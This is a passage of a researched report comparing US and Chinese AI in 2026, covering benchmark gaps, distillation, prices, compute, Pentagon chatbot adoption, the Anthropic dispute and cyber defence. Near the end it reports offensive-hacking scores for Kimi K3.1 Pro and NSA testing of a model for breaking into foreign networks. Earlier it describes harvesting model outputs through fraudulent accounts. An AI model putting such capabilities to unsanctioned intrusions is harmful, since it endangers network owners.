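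His complaint about the published tests has held up better. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 did about as well as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own set, which was fixed in advance and included secret tests, it did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 got 97 per cent on a public set of mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100. On a secret test that required models to rewrite programs in another language, V4 got 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 78.

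*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern more widely, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Training to the test would produce such a difference, and Chaillan said that everybody trained on the tests. A company's habit of reporting the tests on which its model does best would also produce it.

### Distillation

Chaillan also said that DeepSeek had taken in an "immense amount of data" from OpenAI and other companies. Deliberately training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Engineers send a strong model many questions, usually discard the bad answers, and train a weaker model to reproduce the rest. This saves a great deal of computing power because the weaker model learns from finished solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model, using about 800,000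 examples prepared with it to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released.

It is harder to establish whether DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said that it had not done so on purpose, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in a joint report with the House's select committee on China that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of leading American models. The report concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on those outputs. This is harder to prove than the harvesting, because nobody knows how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

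tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and American companies could do something about it. If they are right, a short lag partly reflects how quickly American answers reach China, and it would lengthen if the companies cut off the supply. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

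### The gap in 2026

Estimates for 2026 range from about three months to a year. The widest range comes from a Center for a New American Security report, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could.

| Estimate | Models compared | Gap |
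|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| 虎嗅网, September 2026 | Chinese and American | 3 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
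| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best proprietary models | 93 days |

The shorter estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. This has become a fair substitute for comparing China with the US because the strongest open-weight model is Chinese, although Meta and Amazon have also released open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, at 323 points and Kimi at 337. An American closed model had reached Ergo's level 177 days earlier, so Ergo was about three months behind Kimi.

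CAISI's estimate is the most carefully built but dates from the spring. It gives a model of ability θ a 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)) chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty δ, using the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the published scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any question were about 12.5 times better. Where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. Describing a system's ability with one number hides its particular strengths and weaknesses. DeepSeek was almost level in mathematics but far behind in software work and abstract puzzles.

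Converting points into months also gives inconsistent results. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by 8 points, or four months, in 2026. But in its data the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that steady rate 8 points would take nearly seven months.

A single release can change the estimated gap between American and Chinese AI. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the difference in performance had fallen to 6 per cent in June, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". Raschka put K3 95 days behind at its release.

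In the autumn, open models again came close to the closed leaders and then fell further behind. Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 1 September. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on that index with 55, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 4 December it was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between, which may explain part of the difference, but the American companies had clearly kept improving their models.

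### Price

China's case is stronger on price. The Center for a New American Security found Chinese models selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones. This extreme figure compares prices per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge, and a model that writes at greater length needs more tokens for the same job. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* records that the model used 150 million tokens for the whole set of tests, compared with 87 million for the median model.

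The cost of a finished task is a better measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 a task, 2.8 times less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026) in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. This suggests that Chinese companies have a modest price advantage when models of similar ability are compared. Their low prices do not prove that their costs are low, however. The House committee reported that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and relied on state investment and subsidised computing power.

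### Computing power and electricity

The United States leads China by more in chips than in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. These shares are approximate because the researchers could identify only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose what they own.

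Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show a similar difference. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 16 times as many operations as training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index and Kimi scored 145. Chinese companies have evidently done a lot with less computing power, through careful engineering and perhaps distillation. But a company with more chips can also serve more customers and run more experiments, which a comparison of finished models doesn't measure.

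China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity much faster, while American companies often wait years to connect a data centre to the grid. This advantage is limited for now because China cannot make or buy enough good chips to use the power.

### Use in the economy

By 2026 American companies were adopting Chinese models. The House committee asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. It found that these models were widely used across the economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. It also found that no American open-weight model could compete on price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the date on the report. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American strategy of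 having the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight ones.

An American company that uses a Chinese model benefits from the work that went into it, so such use is not a straightforward Chinese victory. The committee worried about dependence, noting that new licences already required some large users to negotiate separate terms and that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

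AI use inside China is harder to compare. Zhou (2026) reports in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* that the think tank was impressed by China's AI in the physical world. Language model tests do not measure robots or factories, so China could lead in those areas and still trail on every such test.

### Unreleased models and AI-assisted research

All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back stronger systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than the published one.

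AI is also speeding up American research. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had studied Anthropic and found that by October 2026 its models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (吴, 2026, *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, not to faster growth in computing power.

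This can widen the gap in capability even if the lag in months stays the same. If the leader starts improving twice as fast, a follower four months behind is missing as much progress as one eight months behind was before. Chinese researchers can use AI in the same way, but their own models are weaker and they have fewer chips to run them on.

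## Military use of AI and cyber defence since 2021

In February 2025, Chaillan made the narrower claim that the Defense Department was at least five years behind China in military use of AI. The American lead in models does not settle this claim. Testing it means comparing how long each country's forces take to approve a new model, how many people then use it, how secret the networks it runs on are, and which weapons and command systems rely on it. The Pentagon publishes some of this information for office software and much less for weapons, while China publishes almost none. Experts told Euronews that the true extent of China's military AI was unclear, despite the country's public displays of autonomous drones and robot dogs (*Inside China's race to militarise artificial intelligence*, 2026).

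The five years cannot be right for language models, because the models Chaillan named were too new. He told Jekielek that China was rapidly putting the latest models from Baidu, DeepSeek and Alibaba into military networks "across classification levels", but he gave no source for this. Baidu had launched its chatbot in March 2023, less than two years before he spoke, and DeepSeek had released R1 three weeks before. He may have meant that the department would need until 2030 to catch up, or he may have been thinking of older kinds of AI.

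### From JADC2 to Maven

JADC2 continued after the funding dispute that contributed to Chaillan's departure. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, announced that a first usable version was ready. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Defense Department still had no framework to guide investment in the project or measure its progress. Chaillan had similarly complained about documents without results.

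The Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that grew out of Project Maven, is now the nearest thing to the shared network that JADC2 promised. It combines data from many sources to help commanders find targets and plan operations. More than 100,000 people in the department use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps has since begun to widen access under a licence that took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

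The United States has also used AI in war. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Defense News that AI was playing a key role in identifying targets and planning missions against Iran (*Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence*, 2026). China has no comparable public record, partly because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

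### Chatbots for three million people

The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for unclassified work, in June 2024. Chaillan told Jekielek that such home-made tools were "years behind" private companies' products. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, was almost as dismissive in September 2026, when he spoke of "homebrew, bespoke models". *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports his statement that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began.

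In April 2025 the Army, whose own AI service ran on Chaillan's Ask Sage, blocked the Air Force's experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, from its networks over data security concerns. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT at the end of that year. By then the Pentagon had accepted Chaillan's argument that it should buy commercial models, although it bought them from his competitors. His charge that NIPRGPT wasted money is harder to check. He mentioned "millions", a small sum for the Pentagon, and the experiment gave many of the department's staff their first approved chatbot.

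Chaillan's 2021 complaint about Google no longer holds. In February 2025, a week before his interview appeared, the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, which is open to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors.

ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal on 31 August 2026. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), both are cleared for sensitive unclassified data, the same level as Gemini. Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Commercial models were already running on Maven and other classified systems outside the portal.

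The delay between release and approval varies widely. An unnamed official said the department had integrated one version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). But after the Pentagon announced in February that it would add ChatGPT, staff waited almost seven months for it. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes months of that wait to security testing. A new version from an approved supplier can evidently be approved much faster than a new supplier's first product.

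The published user numbers conflict. In June 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users. In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had ever used the portal and that about 500,000 used it "pretty much every day". In the same week, another official said that more than two million people had used it in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used a service, so the officials must have been counting different things or one of them was wrong. Mazol's 500,000, about one in six of the workforce, is the most informative figure because it separates regular users from people who logged in once.

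Regular use may still be fairly modest. The portal mainly helps with planning, policy, logistics and administration. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes one official as saying that 20 minutes' work with a paid chatbot at home took four hours on government systems. The official could not connect the portal to an inbox or build agents, which are AI programs that carry out several steps on their own. Yet Harper reports a senior official's claim that the workforce had built 100,000 agents, so access to the feature may vary by office. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that computing power was also short, both at the Pentagon ("We don't have the capacity") and across the industry.

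### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, like Google in 2018, resisted some military uses of its AI. Its contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", and on 26 February Anthropic refused to accept those terms. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

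Carrying out the order caused a lot of confusion. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them they could ignore the instruction for now, ChinaTechNews reported. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was still allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

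The courts also disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin blocked the blacklisting but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, in a parallel case under a 2018 procurement law, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

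Chaillan could cite this episode as proof that American companies can refuse their own military, which a Chinese company would find very hard to do. But it weakens his claim that a "massive wall" kept the best American models out of the department, which had been using a frontier model so widely on classified networks that removing it took more than six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on one model. Chaillan had warned against such reliance in 2025, though avoiding it was also Ask Sage's main selling point.

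### What China's military has shown

The published Chinese evidence is mostly research papers, exhibitions and state television. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Defense News that China's open academic literature was "frank" that the country could not currently close the overall gap with the United States in military AI. This is some evidence of a gap, because Chinese academics have little to gain from belittling their own army. But they may not know about secret programmes, and researchers everywhere describe gaps when they want funding to close them.

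Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, describes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Military researchers feared that AI would help American forces find and strike China's missiles before it could fire them. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science, wrote that the United States could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. They were writing about what might become possible, and military planners are expected to consider the worst case. Still, a military that believed itself five years ahead would probably not write like this. Chaillan, who was sure that China was ahead, was an American insider, and like the Chinese researchers he knew his own side's failings best.

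Drone swarms are the main exception. One Taiwan-based analyst told Defense News that China may have passed the United States in AI for drone swarms. Chinese state television broadcast a January test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. In March it showed the full operating sequence of Atlas, a system that launches swarms from a ground vehicle. Chaillan told Jekielek that he had pushed for a special office for swarms in 2018 and that the United States had "not done nearly enough" since.

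A research institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group wrote in September that looking impressive was not the same as being effective in combat, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026). The institute said that China was speeding up its move from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to large-scale use, which implies that the move was unfinished. The American effort is unfinished too. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes, and DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo aims for it to start work by 1 October 2027.

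China's military also has a management problem. Writers in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, and cited as a model Delta, a Ukrainian system that gives front-line units a shared picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers make their own decisions, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Defense News that China's commanders value AI advice partly because most of their people have never been in combat.

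### Has military-civil fusion worked?

Chaillan assumed that because Chinese companies must share their technology, the military would quickly put it to use. Some evidence from 2025 supports him. In March, two months after DeepSeek released R1, the South China Morning Post reported that a military hospital had approved the model to help its doctors plan treatment. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had already shown an autonomous support vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. The Pentagon's whole workforce got its first frontier model ten months after Chaillan spoke. He may therefore have been right that China was quicker to adopt new chatbots in early 2025, but the documented difference is a matter of months.

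In other cases the Chinese military has used or sought foreign technology. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Baptista 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). They would have had less reason to do this if domestic companies had been supplying everything they wanted. Papers and patents do not, however, show that the military has put these systems into service. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have also tried to get advanced Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in August 2026.

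Civil-military fusion seems to work best where China's civilian industry already leads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes civilian drone research as a likely source of future military technology and China as far ahead in batteries, which determine how far a small drone can fly and how much it can carry. Laws that make companies share technology cannot supply the military with advanced chips that the companies do not have. Access to technology also does not guarantee that a military will use it, as Elbaum (2026) argues about the American forces in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*.

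The five-year claim fails on the public evidence. By late 2026 the United States had more documented users, frontier models on classified networks and experience of using AI in war, while China may have led in swarms. A secret Chinese programme could change that judgement, but Chaillan has produced no evidence of one.

### Cyber defence

Chaillan's phrase "kindergarten level" was rude, but auditors had described serious weaknesses for years. In 2018 the GAO reported that testers had found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapon systems that the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case two testers gained full control of a system within a day. Agencies have been fixing their weaknesses slowly. By May 2024 they had fully carried out nearly two-thirds of the 1,610 cyber security recommendations that the GAO had made since 2010, but had not finished the other 567.

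China took advantage of such weaknesses, though its two best-known campaigns mainly hit private companies. Microsoft exposed one group, Volt Typhoon, in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies said it had broken into communications, energy, transport and water networks, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a crisis. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years, they said. Volt Typhoon was therefore already inside some American networks when Chaillan warned in October 2021 that China might cut off electricity before attacking Taiwan, which was probably his best prediction.

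Salt Typhoon, an espionage campaign against telephone companies, became public in 2024. It also compromised the network of one state's Army National Guard for about nine months. In December 2024 the Treasury blamed Chinese state hackers for a separate breach of its computers.

These intrusions show that Chinese hackers were capable and that many American networks were poorly defended. But American operations against China are secret, so the intrusions alone can't establish Chaillan's 2021 claim that China led in cyber overall. China also accuses the US of hacking, and in October 2025 it said the NSA had broken into its national time service.

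Senior NSA officials argued in 2026 that without the AI model Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems, ChinaTechNews reported. The agency was also testing whether the model could get into well-protected foreign networks. Both uses depend on the model's skill at finding flaws, so the United States gains most while its models are better than China's. Agencies must still repair the flaws, on systems that may be decades old, and the GAO's figures suggest that repairs are where they fall behind.

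China's civilian companies are not far behind in this skill. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent. A test score does not show that a model could break into a defended network. The model's weights are public, so China's armed forces, like anyone else, can run it on their own computers without asking the company.
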